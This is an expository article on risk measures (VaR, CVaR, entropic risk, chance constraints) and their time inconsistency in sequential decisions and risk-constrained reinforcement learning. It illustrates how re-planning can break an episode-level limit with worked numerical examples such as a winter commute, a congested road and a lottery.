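# Time inconsistency of risk measures in sequential decisions

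## Risk limits and risk measures in sequential decisions

A risk measure is a function that turns an uncertain loss into one number, larger for riskier losses. Banks use risk measures to set the capital they hold against bad markets. Robotics engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (training software agents by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal) have borrowed them to limit how badly a robot or software agent may do. Such an agent acts many times and learns something between actions. This can lead to time inconsistency, where a plan that meets the limit at the outset no longer looks acceptable, or no longer looks best, when the agent measures the risk again later.

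A self-driving car is a simple example of why one might limit something other than the average. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that, on average, the car does not crash. Planning for the worst case is no better, since a car that must never crash would stay in the garage. Most risk measures in use lie between these two extremes, and the choice among them has practical consequences. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk (both defined below) in its guidelines on market risk.

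### A winter of driving as a decision process

The standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state-action pair, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each transition. Reversing the sign of the rewards turns them into losses, so that larger is worse.

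Every Monday, for the twelve weeks of winter, a commuter chooses between two actions, driving to work or taking the bus. The state records the week, whether the roads are icy, whether the seasonal forecast is for a hard or a mild winter, and whether the car still runs. If the commuter drives, the car may have an accident, which is more likely on ice, and then it stays in a repair shop until spring. Each week adds a cost, such as the hours spent commuting, and an accident also adds a loss, the repair bill. The process has a finite horizon because it stops after week twelve, and one run through the twelve weeks is an episode. The process is Markov, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

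"Take the bus this week" is an action. A policy, or plan, is a rule that gives an action for every situation the commuter may reach, including those that never come up. "Drive when the roads are clear, otherwise take the bus" is a Markov policy, because it needs only the current state. "Drive on ice at most three times this winter" is history-dependent, because the commuter has to keep count. Grand-Clément remarks that history-dependent policies can be difficult to store and deploy. An agent that minimises expected total loss does not need them, because some Markov policy is always optimal. But when a risk measure applies to the total loss, the best policy need not be Markov, as Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) note in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*.

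A policy does not determine what the winter will cost. It determines a probability distribution over what the winter will cost. Write C for the total cost of the episode and X for its total loss, both under a policy π. A risk-limited task then has the form

minimise E[C] over policies π, subject to ρ(X) ≤ d,

where ρ is a risk measure and d a threshold. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, study two versions of this problem, one with a limit on conditional value at risk and one with a limit on the probability of a large total. In the first they discount later amounts. In the second they do not, on the ground that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. A limit on the expected total is the more common choice in reinforcement learning, but *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*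 (2022) makes the obvious complaint against it: people usually care about the event that the total goes over the threshold, and a limit on the average does not control that event directly. More recent work, such as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), again trains agents under a limit on the conditional value at risk of the summed costs. In all of these the risk measure applies once, at the start, to the total for the episode. That makes it a static, or episode, risk measure.

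### Five measures of one loss

*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, a tutorial (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017), uses the example of an uninsured car worth $10,000. The car has no accident with probability 92%, a minor accident costing $2,500 with probability 7.5%, and a major accident costing the full $10,000 with probability 0.5%. Suppose the commuter's loss X has this distribution over a winter of driving every week.

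The expectation is 0.075 × 2,500 + 0.005 × 10,000 = $237.50, and the worst case is $10,000. The worst case is often useless as a limit, because a disturbance with a bell-curve distribution has no largest value. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) gives this as the reason for using risk constraints.

Value at risk, or VaR, at level α is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

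VaR_α(X) = min{z : P(X > z) ≤ α}.

At α = 0.05, $0 is too small to be the VaR because the loss exceeds it 8% of the time. The loss exceeds $2,500 only 0.5% of the time, so the VaR is $2,500.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called average value at risk or expected shortfall, is the average of the worst α fraction of losses. The worst 5% of winters consist of the 0.5% with a major accident and another 4.5% with a minor one, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is (0.005 × 10,000 + 0.045 × 2,500)/0.05 = $3,250. As α falls towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst-case loss, and at α = 1 it is the expected loss. Chow and colleagues write the 5% level as 0.95, while Majumdar and Pavone write it as 0.05.

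A larger loss in the tail can raise CVaR without changing VaR. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh raise the cost of the major accident to $1 million and keep the probabilities the same. VaR at 0.05 stays at $2,500, while CVaR rises from $3,250 to $102,250.

CVaR also has a formula that avoids sorting the outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = min over τ of { τ + E[(X − τ)+]/α },

where (X − τ)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds τ, or zero if it does not. Raising τ by a dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes P(X > τ)/α dollars off the second, so it pays to raise τ until the probability of exceeding it has fallen to α. That point is the VaR. For the car, τ = 0 gives 237.50/0.05 = $4,750, τ = 2,500 gives 2,500 + 37.50/0.05 = $3,250, and τ = 10,000 gives $10,000. The minimum is the $3,250 found before. The formula matters for two reasons. One is that the shortcut of averaging all losses at or above the VaR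 goes wrong when single outcomes carry a lump of probability. Here it would average over the worst 8% and give about $2,969, and Petrik and Ghavamzadeh point out that the shortcut loses convexity, a property explained below. The other is computational. For a fixed τ the expression is an ordinary expectation, so Chow and colleagues search for a policy and a τ together such that τ + E[(X − τ)+]/α ≤ d. Any such pair meets the CVaR limit, because the expression is never below CVaR, and every policy that meets the limit has such a τ, namely its VaR.

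The entropic risk measure weights large losses exponentially:

(1/γ) log E[exp(γX)], with γ > 0.

With γ = 0.0001 per dollar, the entropic risk measure gives about $295 for the car, and with γ = 0.001 about $4,718. It approaches the expectation as γ goes to 0 and the worst case as γ grows. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), Howard and Matheson applied it to Markov decision processes in 1972, but practitioners often prefer VaR or CVaR. One likely reason is that people have no ready intuition for γ. Chow and colleagues call selecting it "often challenging".

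So the commuter with a $3,000 limit may drive every week if the limit applies to the expectation, VaR at 0.05 or the entropic measure with γ = 0.0001, but not if it applies to CVaR at 0.05 or the worst case.

### Chance constraints

Many safety requirements concern an event and not an amount: the robot must not hit the wall, the car must not be wrecked. A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that such a failure occurs during the episode. Let F be the failure and let 1_F be its indicator, a variable that equals 1 if F happens and 0 if it does not. Then

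E[1_F] = 1 × P(F) + 0 × (1 − P(F)) = P(F),

so a chance constraint P(F) ≤ α is a limit on an expectation. In a decision process the designer can charge a loss of 1 on the first entry into a failure state and 0 everywhere else, and the expected total is then the failure probability. The identity does not make the number easy to compute. The robot planner in *Convex Risk Bounded Continuous-Time Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Nonconvex Environments* (2021) starts from it, and then replaces the indicator with a polynomial that lies above it.

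The same constraint is also a limit on VaR, since P(X > d) ≤ α holds if and only if VaR_α(X) ≤ d. This is because P(X > z) never increases as z rises, so the amounts z with P(X > z) ≤ α are exactly those from VaR_α(X) upwards. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a CVaR limit with the same α and d is at least as strict.

CVaR adds little when applied to a failure indicator 1_F, because a CVaR limit on a 0/1 variable is a chance constraint with a lower threshold. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, shows this. If failure has probability p ≤ α, the worst α fraction of episodes contains all the failures, so CVaR_α(1_F) = p/α. A limit CVaR_α(1_F) ≤ c, with c below 1, therefore means p ≤ cα. With α = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the failure probability may be at most 2.5%.

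### Coherence and law invariance

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed a list of properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and a measure that has all of them is coherent. In the form that Tamar and colleagues use there are four:

- Monotonicity: if X is at most Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: a certain extra loss c raises the risk by exactly c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
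- Convexity: a mixture of two losses is no riskier than the same mixture of their risks, so ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1.
- Positive homogeneity: scaling the loss scales the risk, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0.

Expectation, worst case and CVaR satisfy all four properties, but VaR fails convexity. Suppose two parked cars each have an independent 4% chance of needing a $1,000 repair. For either car, VaR at 0.05 is zero, because 4% is below 5%. Someone who owns half of each car pays at least $500 with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so VaR rises to $500 and spreading the risk appears to increase it. CVaR at 0.05 falls from $800 for one car to $516 for the two halves.

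The entropic measure is convex but fails positive homogeneity. Doubling every loss in the uninsured-car example raises it from $295 to $775, rather than to $589, so a change of currency can change the ranking of risks unless γ changes with it. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's slides mistakenly list translation invariance as the property it fails, but adding c to X adds exactly c to the result. The popular rule "mean plus variance" violates monotonicity. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but it scores 3.75 against 3.4375, so a robot that minimises the score picks the second.

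A risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the largest expected loss over some fixed set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. In the car example this limit is 20, so the probability of the major accident can rise from 0.5% to 10%, and the minor one can take the remaining 90%. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 2,500 = $3,250, as before.

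A risk measure is law invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. Let X be a loss of 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let Y be the reverse. A law-invariant measure gives X and Y the same risk. A coherent measure need not be law invariant, since the rule "take the loss on heads" satisfies all four coherence axioms but gives 1 for X and 0 for Y. All five measures above are law invariant, so each gives the same risk to two policies with the same distribution of total loss, even if the losses fall in different weeks.

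### Risk judged with later information

All the figures so far are for a commuter who knows nothing yet. Suppose now that a forecast arrives before the first Monday. With probability 1/4 it announces a hard winter, in which the chances of no accident, a minor one and a major one are 77%, 21% and 2%. Otherwise the winter will be mild, and the chances are 97%, 3% and 0%. Averaged over the two forecasts, these are the original 92%, 7.5% and 0.5%. To condition on the information available at time t is to replace the original probabilities with the ones that hold given everything the agent has observed by then. The risk of driving every week then depends on the news:

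| Measure (α = 0.05, γ = 0.0001) | Before the forecast | Hard winter | Mild winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $237.50 | $725 | $75 |
| VaR | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
| CVaR | $3,250 | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Entropic | $295 | $899 | $85 |
| Worst case | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 |

A conditional risk measure ρ_t assigns to a loss X its risk given the information at time t. That information depends on the history, so ρ_t(X) is random when seen from the start. The conditional CVaR of the winter, for instance, is $5,500 with probability 1/4 and $1,500 with probability 3/4. Acciaio and Penner (2010), in *Dynamic risk measures*, restate the axioms with amounts already known at time t in place of constants. In terms of losses, a repair bill m that the commuter has received by week t adds its full amount to the risk: ρ_t(X + m) = ρ_t(X) + m. The conditional entropic measure is (1/γ) log E[exp(γX)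 | information at t]. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the "conditional" in conditional value at risk refers to the condition that the loss lies in the tail, not to information that arrives over time, and that plain CVaR is a static measure.

A dynamic risk measure is a sequence ρ_0, ρ_1, …, ρ_T of conditional risk measures, one for each time step. The first uses no information and is an ordinary static measure. *Financial Resilience Evaluation* (2026) requires only monotonicity at each time, which does not tie the risk at one date to the risk at the next. The expectation does have such a tie, because its later values average to the earlier one: 725/4 + 75 × 3/4 = 237.50. For CVaR, the later values average $2,500, but the value before the forecast is $3,250. Under a limit of $4,000, the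 plan to drive every week meets the limit in autumn but breaks it when the forecast is for a hard winter.

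## How re-planning breaks a limit set at the start

An agent whose risk jumps after bad news, as the commuter's does when the forecast is for a hard winter, may well re-plan. Re-planning means solving the decision problem again from the current state instead of following the original plan. Many robots do this at every step. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the controller plans several steps ahead, takes only the first action, and then plans again from the state it reaches.

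Re-planning is harmless if the agent only wants to minimise an expected total. Most algorithms for Markov decision processes rest on Bellman's principle of optimality, which guarantees that if a plan is optimal at the start, it stays optimal from every state it can lead to. Solving again therefore gives the same plan or one just as good. This guarantee can fail when there is a limit on the whole episode, as Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) for limits on how often, on average, a process visits certain states. It can fail even if the agent keeps the same limit, risk measure and beliefs about the odds, and only applies them again later.

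### A road that may be congested

An agent has to drive a road that proves clear or congested with probability 0.5 each, and it sees the traffic before it chooses a speed. Driving slowly costs 5 on a clear road and 10 on a congested one. Driving fast on a clear road costs 2, but 10 with probability 0.25. Driving fast in congestion costs 4, but 20 with probability 0.25. The limit is an episode CVaR at level 0.5 of at most 9, so the worse half of all episodes may cost no more than 9 on average. There are four plans:

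| If clear | If congested | Expected cost | Episode CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 7.5 | 10 |
| fast | fast | 6 | 9.5 |
| fast | slow | 7 | 10 |
| slow | fast | 6.5 | 8.75 |

Only the plan in the bottom row meets the limit. Its cost is 20 with probability 0.125, 5 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.375. The worse half of the distribution consists of all the 20s and 0.375 of probability from the 5s, so the CVaR is (0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 5)/0.5 = 8.75.

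Suppose the agent adopts this plan, finds the road congested, and applies CVaR at the same level to the rest of the episode. If it drives fast, the worse half of the outcomes is split equally between 20 and 4, so the CVaR is 12. Driving slowly costs 10 for certain. Both figures are above 9, but 10 is smaller, so the agent slows down. On a clear road, the CVaR is 5 for driving slowly and 6 for driving fast. An agent that re-plans this way always drives slowly, and its episode CVaR is 10. It has broken the limit by switching to the action that looks safer. An agent that minimised expected cost under the renewed limit would drive fast on the clear road, where a CVaR of 6 meets the limit, and its episode CVaR would also be 10.

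The two calculations disagree because the worse half contains different drives in each. In the calculation from the start, driving fast in congestion puts 12.5% of episodes at 20 but lowers the other congested drives from 10 to 4. Those drives leave the worse half, and clear-road drives, at 5 each, replace them. Once the car is in congestion, the calculation no longer includes clear-road drives, so the worse half includes some of the 4s, and the 20s count twice as much as they did from the start.

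So the best speed in congestion depends on the cost of a clear road that the agent is not on. If the clear road cost 8 at either speed, driving fast in congestion would give an episode CVaR of 11, and driving slowly would give 10.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a similar example at level 0.1. With rewards written as losses, the agent's first move leads to a loss of −2 (a gain of 2) with probability 0.9 and to a second choice with probability 0.1. There it can take 0 for certain, or a gamble that loses 2 with probability 0.1 and gains 1 with probability 0.9. At the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of −0.7, which is better than the 0 from planning to decline. But if the agent reaches the second choice and applies CVaR again at the same level, the gamble's CVaR is 2, which is worse than 0, so the agent declines.

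Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid above a lava pit. Leaving the grid on the right gains 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling in loses 15. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. With its CVaR level fixed at 0.18 in every state, the agent sets out to the right, but if it slips to a lower row it turns back and leaves on the left. Continuing to the right would have given a better CVaR, measured from the start.

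Such reversals can leave the agent worse off than if it had never begun. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, describe an investor with one unit of money, two periods and two assets. One asset keeps its value, and the other doubles or halves with equal probability in each period. The investor maximises the average of expected final wealth and mean final wealth in the worst 5% of cases. Because there are four equally likely outcomes, the mean in the worst 5% of cases is the final wealth in the worst outcome.

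The optimal plan puts half the money in the risky asset. If that goes badly, the investor has 0.75 and moves it all to the safe asset. If it goes well, the investor has 1.5 and puts it all in the risky asset, because a loss would leave 0.75, which is no worse than the result of a bad first period. But after a good first period, that bad result can no longer happen. The investor solves the problem again, finds that the gamble would lower the worst outcome from 1.5 to 0.75, and puts everything in the safe asset. The plan scores 1.031, but the decisions actually taken score 0.9375, less than the 1 from keeping all the money in the safe asset from the beginning. Rudloff and colleagues report this 9.09% gap between the plan and the decisions taken. In their calculations with ten periods and a weight of 0.8 on the tail, the gap reaches almost 68%.

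### An allowance that starts again

The driver and the investor both became more cautious when they re-planned. With a chance constraint, re-planning more often leads to the opposite error, too little caution. Suppose an episode has two steps and the probability of failure is limited to 10% per episode. The agent plans to take a 5% risk at each step, so the probability of failing at least once is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, which is within the limit.

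Suppose the agent survives the first step and plans again under the same limit. With only one step left, it takes a 10% risk, which the limit allows, perhaps because the riskier action is faster. This raises the probability of failure over both steps to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%. In 1,000 episodes, 50 fail at the first step, and 95 of the 950 survivors fail at the second. Each plan kept the probability of failing from then on to at most 10%, but the limit was meant to cover the whole episode.

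The more steps there are, the further re-planning can push the failure rate above the original limit. An agent that takes a fresh 10% risk of failure at each of ten steps fails in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of episodes. That is the extreme case, because an agent with ten steps ahead of it has reason to save some of its allowance for later. But the agent still exceeds the limit if it re-plans after each step and always plans to spread a fresh 10% evenly over the steps that remain. With n steps left, it survives the next one with probability 0.9^(1/n). It therefore survives the whole episode with probability 0.9^(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 73%, and fails 27% of the time.

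*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes three safety limits used in control. They limit the probability of breaking one constraint at one time, any constraint at one time, or any constraint at any time, which the paper calls "mission-wide". For a car, the mission-wide limit bounds the probability of a collision over the whole drive. The paper explains that engineers often use the other two because the mission-wide probability depends on the entire trajectory, which makes it much harder to handle. To its authors' knowledge, no stochastic form of model predictive control at that time explicitly guaranteed a mission-wide limit. Controllers of that kind re-plan constantly, and a limit that applies separately at each time does not stop the risks from adding up.

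Under the original plan, the probability of failure during the episode is 9.75% at the start. After the first step it is 100% if the agent has failed and 5% if it has not, which still averages 9.75% (0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5%). The controller in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) relies on this property, that the remaining probability of safety is conserved on average. An agent that renews its allowance after surviving the first step breaks this property, because it raises the 5% to 10% and cannot undo the failures that have already happened, so the average rises.

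### Squander or save

The most quoted example in this literature is a lottery from Chong, Miller and Adaska's *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011), which they devised as a contrast to an example by Haviv. Chow and Pavone's *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) mistakenly credits the lottery to Haviv.

In Chow and Pavone's version, a person has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and then either squanders money or saves it. After a win, squandering brings a satisfaction of 50 and certain bankruptcy, while saving brings 30 and a 5% risk of bankruptcy. After a loss, squandering brings 20 and a 40% risk, while saving brings 10 and a 20% risk. The person wants to maximize average satisfaction while keeping the overall probability of bankruptcy at or below 30%.

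| After a win | After a loss | Probability of bankruptcy | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| squander | squander | 46% | 23 |
| save | squander | 36.5% | 21 |
| squander | save | 28% | 14 |
| save | save | 18.5% | 12 |

The best plan within the 30% limit on the probability of bankruptcy is to squander after a win and save after a loss. But if the limit still applies after a win, the person has to save, because squandering leads to certain bankruptcy. After a loss, the limit also rules out squandering, so the person saves as planned. A person who re-plans therefore always saves. The probability of bankruptcy is then 18.5%, well below the limit, but the expected satisfaction is 12 instead of 14.

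The probability of bankruptcy is an expectation, so its earlier value is the average of its later values, weighted by their probabilities: 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. But a limit can hold for an average without holding for every value in it, so a risk measure can be time consistent even when a limit on it is not.

Many people will feel that the winner is right to save and that the plan was foolish. Chong and colleagues agree that something is wrong with the plan. It permits squandering only because winning is so unlikely that what happens afterwards barely changes the total. With these numbers, a plan to go bankrupt after a win meets the limit only if the probability of winning is at most 12.5%.

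A limit on variance can produce an even stranger plan. In another example from Chow and Pavone, the agent pays 0 or 10 at the first step with equal probability, and then 10 at the second step, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the best plan is to pay 20 at the second step whenever the first step was free, so that the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. But an agent that re-plans after a free first step will choose to pay 10, because paying 10 and paying 20 both have zero variance from that point on. This breaks the original limit, although the agent never pays more in total than it would have under the original plan.

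Haviv's own example, which Chong and colleagues reproduce, makes re-planning harder to defend. The process ends up in one of several groups of states that it can never leave, and the expected share of time spent in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. With probability 0.5 the process goes straight to a group where that share is 20% and the agent has no choice to make. Otherwise the agent chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states. Seen from the start, b would give 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the plan must be a. An agent that re-plans when it reaches the choice compares only b's 10% with the 12.5% limit, and takes b. If it does this every time, it breaks the limit to earn more money.

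### What the failures share

The direction of the error varies. The driver slows down and breaks the limit. The agent with the renewed allowance takes more risk and breaks it too, as does the agent in Haviv's example. The lottery winner takes less risk, keeps the limit, and loses value. But the same four premises hold in each case, and dropping one of them is enough to remove the conflict:

| Premise | Example | What happens without the premise |
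|---|---|---|
| The limit is judged over all branches at once. | Lottery | A separate 30% limit after a win and after a loss makes the person plan to save in both cases, and re-planning changes nothing. |
| The agent solves the problem again from the branch it is in. | Road | An agent that keeps to its plan drives fast in congestion, and the episode CVaR stays at 8.75. |
| The agent judges only what remains. | Renewed allowance | An agent that also counts the first step's 5% finds that a further 10% would bring the episode to 14.5%, and declines. |
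| The agent keeps no record of the risk already used or granted to other branches. | Haviv's example | An agent that remembers how much of the limit the other branch uses has too little left for action b. |

Each of these changes has a drawback. Separate limits in each branch are stricter than the original limit and may be impossible to meet. On the congested road, slow driving has a cost of 10 and fast driving has a CVaR of 12, so a limit of 9 in every branch rules out both. In Haviv's example, no plan can meet the 12.5% limit in every branch, because half the time the process enters a group where the share of bad states is 20% whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. Action b is then permitted from the start, and re-planning doesn't change the plan, but the overall share of bad states is 15%, which exceeds the original 12.5%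 limit.

An agent that refuses to re-plan keeps the original limit, a policy known as precommitment. It then has to drive fast through congestion even though driving slowly is better by its own risk measure, applied at that point. An agent that counts what might have happened in other scenarios makes the same decisions, so the same objection applies. Shapiro's definition of time consistency, which both Chong and colleagues and Rudloff and colleagues cite, requires that an optimal decision not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. Driving fast through congestion violates this requirement because whether it is optimal depends on the cost of the clear road.

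An agent cannot judge the risk of a whole episode unless it has stored something about earlier steps and other branches. For a limit on an expectation, such as the probability of failure, it needs to store only one number, the risk allowance left for the state it has reached. It can then re-plan from that state by considering only what remains.

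## What time consistency means for a measure, a plan and a limit

The commuter's risk jumped after a forecast, the driver's plan stopped looking best in congestion, and the lottery winner's plan broke a limit it had met before the draw. Researchers call all of this time inconsistency, but the term covers separate properties of measures, plans and limits, and a problem can have one without the others. As De Lara and Leclère observe in *Time-Consistency*, people who study dynamic risk measures use "time consistency" for how a measure's successive evaluations fit together, while people who study control use it for how the solutions of successive planning problems fit together. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, uses "time consistency" for plans and "dynamic consistency" for measures, but many authors treat the two terms as synonyms.

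Economists had the idea of time consistency before anyone applied it to risk measures. Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, credit the idea to Strotz's work in the mid-1950s on people who plan their consumption, reconsider the plan later, and may or may not stick to it.

### A measure

Let ρ_t(X) be the risk of a loss X judged at time t, as before. A dynamic risk measure is time consistent if, whenever it ranks X at or below Y in every state tomorrow, it also ranks X at or below Y today. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give this property in several equivalent forms, of which three matter here:

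- Order preservation: if ρ_{t+1}(X) ≤ ρ_{t+1}(Y) in every state, then ρ_t(X) ≤ ρ_t(Y).
- Equality preservation: if ρ_{t+1}(X) = ρ_{t+1}(Y) in every state, then ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(Y).
- Recursion: ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)).

The recursion can take the risk of a risk because the agent learns ρ_{t+1}(X) only at time t + 1, so at time t it is an uncertain loss. Under the recursion, the agent can replace X with this loss without changing the risk at time t. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) counts gains as positive, so its recursion has a minus sign, ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(−ρ_{t+1}(X)). It calls the property strong time consistency to distinguish it from weaker notions.

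The proof that the three forms agree requires monotonicity, translation invariance for amounts already known, and ρ_t(0) = 0. The last two imply that if a loss Z is known at time t + 1, its risk at that time is Z, since ρ_{t+1}(Z) = ρ_{t+1}(0) + Z = Z.

The recursion ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)) implies order preservation. If ρ_{t+1}(X) ≤ ρ_{t+1}(Y) in every state, monotonicity gives ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)) ≤ ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(Y)), which by the recursion is ρ_t(X) ≤ ρ_t(Y). Order preservation implies equality preservation, because two equal numbers are each at most the other. Equality preservation in turn implies the recursion. Let Y = ρ_{t+1}(X). Y is known at time t + 1, so ρ_{t+1}(Y) = Y = ρ_{t+1}(X) in every state. Equality preservation then gives ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(Y) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(X)).

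Gérard and colleagues show that part of this holds with almost no assumptions. If futures that tie in tomorrow's evaluation always tie in today's, then today's evaluation depends on the future only through tomorrow's, even when neither is monotone or translation invariant.

Many decision problems have a cost at every step instead of one loss at the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses this definition of time consistency for cost sequences: if two sequences have the same cost now, and the rest of the first is no riskier than the rest of the second at the next step, then the whole first sequence is no riskier than the second now. This is equivalent to the earlier definition when the measure applies to the total cost and is translation invariant, because the shared cost adds the same amount to both risks.

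The expectation, the worst case and the entropic measure all satisfy the recursion. The average of the later averages is the overall average, and the largest of the later maxima is the overall maximum. For the entropic measure, exp(γρ_{t+1}(X)) is the conditional expectation of exp(γX) at time t + 1, so averaging it over tomorrow's states gives E[exp(γX)]. With the commuter's figures, (1/γ) log(¼ exp(899γ) + ¾ exp(85γ)) at γ = 0.0001 comes to about $295, the entropic risk before the forecast. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts the entropic measure because it satisfies the recursion.

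CVaR does not satisfy the recursion. Suppose that tomorrow the world is in state U or state D with probability 0.5 each. A loss X is 20 with probability 0.25 in U and otherwise zero there, and it is 10 for certain in D. Another loss, Y, is always 11. CVaR at level 0.5 gives these figures:

| Loss | Tomorrow, in U | Tomorrow, in D | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Y | 11 | 11 | 11 |

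X is less risky than Y in both states tomorrow but riskier than Y today. In U, the worse half of the outcomes for X is split equally between 20 and 0, which averages 10. Today, X is 20 with probability 0.125, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.375, so the worse half consists of all the 20s and some of the 10s, and averages (0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 10)/0.5 = 12.5. The 10s from state D have displaced the zeros from state U, just as the clear-road drives displaced some of the congested ones. Someone who must choose between X and Y today takes Y, knowing that tomorrow X will be less risky by the same measure, whichever state occurs.

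Two losses can also have equal risk tomorrow in every case but unequal risk today. Gérard and colleagues take four equally likely outcomes and reveal tomorrow whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last two. The first loss is 3, 3, 2, 1 across the four outcomes, and the second is 1, 3, 2, 2. Tomorrow, both losses have a CVaR at 0.5 of 3 if the outcome is one of the first two, and 2 if it is one of the last two. Today, the CVaR is 3 for the first loss and 2.5 for the second.

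VaR also fails the recursion in general, although it satisfies it for the uninsured car, with $2,500 on both sides. It fails for a loss of 1 that occurs with probability 8% in U and never in D. At level 0.05, the VaR of this loss tomorrow is 1 in U and 0 in D, and the VaR today of those two numbers is 1. But the probability of the loss as of today is only 4%, so its VaR today is 0.

In the example with X and Y, no measure used tomorrow is time consistent with CVaR today. Let m be the risk that tomorrow's measure gives X in state U, and let W be the loss that equals X − m in U and zero in D. By translation invariance, W has zero risk in both states tomorrow, so under the recursion its risk today must also be zero. But W is 20 − m with probability 0.125, −m with probability 0.375 and 0 with probability 0.5. If m is below 20, the worse half consists of the positive losses and some zeros, and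 its average is (20 − m)/4, which is above zero. So m has to be 20. The risk of X tomorrow is then 20 in U and 10 in D. Today's CVaR of those two numbers is 20, but today's CVaR of X is 12.5. The calculation illustrates a general result of Beiglböck and colleagues. If the system is time consistent and today's measure gives a positive risk to any loss that is never negative and is sometimes positive, then today's measure determines all the later ones.

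### A plan

An optimal plan is time consistent if the rest of it remains optimal in every state the agent later reaches. This definition is incomplete without a rule for how the agent compares plans in those states. In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) call Bellman's principle of optimality "quite vague" because it leaves open what optimality means at later stages. Their definition assigns a conditional measure to each later stage, and a plan is consistent or inconsistent only relative to those measures.

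On the road that may be congested, the plan with the lowest episode CVaR (slow if clear, fast if congested) is inconsistent if the agent judges it by CVaR again in congestion. But suppose the agent instead compares speeds by the expected amount by which the cost exceeds 5:

| State | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 |
| Congested | 5 | 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 |

By this criterion, going slow is better on a clear road and going fast is better in congestion, so the plan is consistent. The number 5 is the VaR of the total cost under the plan, which is the best τ in the minimisation formula for CVaR. With τ fixed at 5, only an expectation remains to minimise. Shapiro and Pichler use this to argue that, with the right choice of later criteria, "any problem could be made time consistent". *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) also starts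 from a given policy and builds the conditional measures around it.

But 5 is the cost of driving slowly on a clear road, so in congestion this criterion counts a scenario that can no longer happen. Shapiro (2008) proposed a rule against this in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, so whether the driver's plan counts as time consistent depends on whether one accepts that rule.

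A time-consistent measure makes it much easier to find a time-consistent plan, but it does not guarantee that every optimal plan is time-consistent. Suppose a plan minimises the risk today, but a better continuation exists in some state tomorrow. The agent can switch to that continuation in that state and change nothing else. By order preservation, the new plan is no riskier today than the old one, so it is also optimal. A unique optimal plan must therefore be time-consistent, since otherwise the switch would produce a second optimal plan. When several plans tie for the optimum, some of them can be time-inconsistent.

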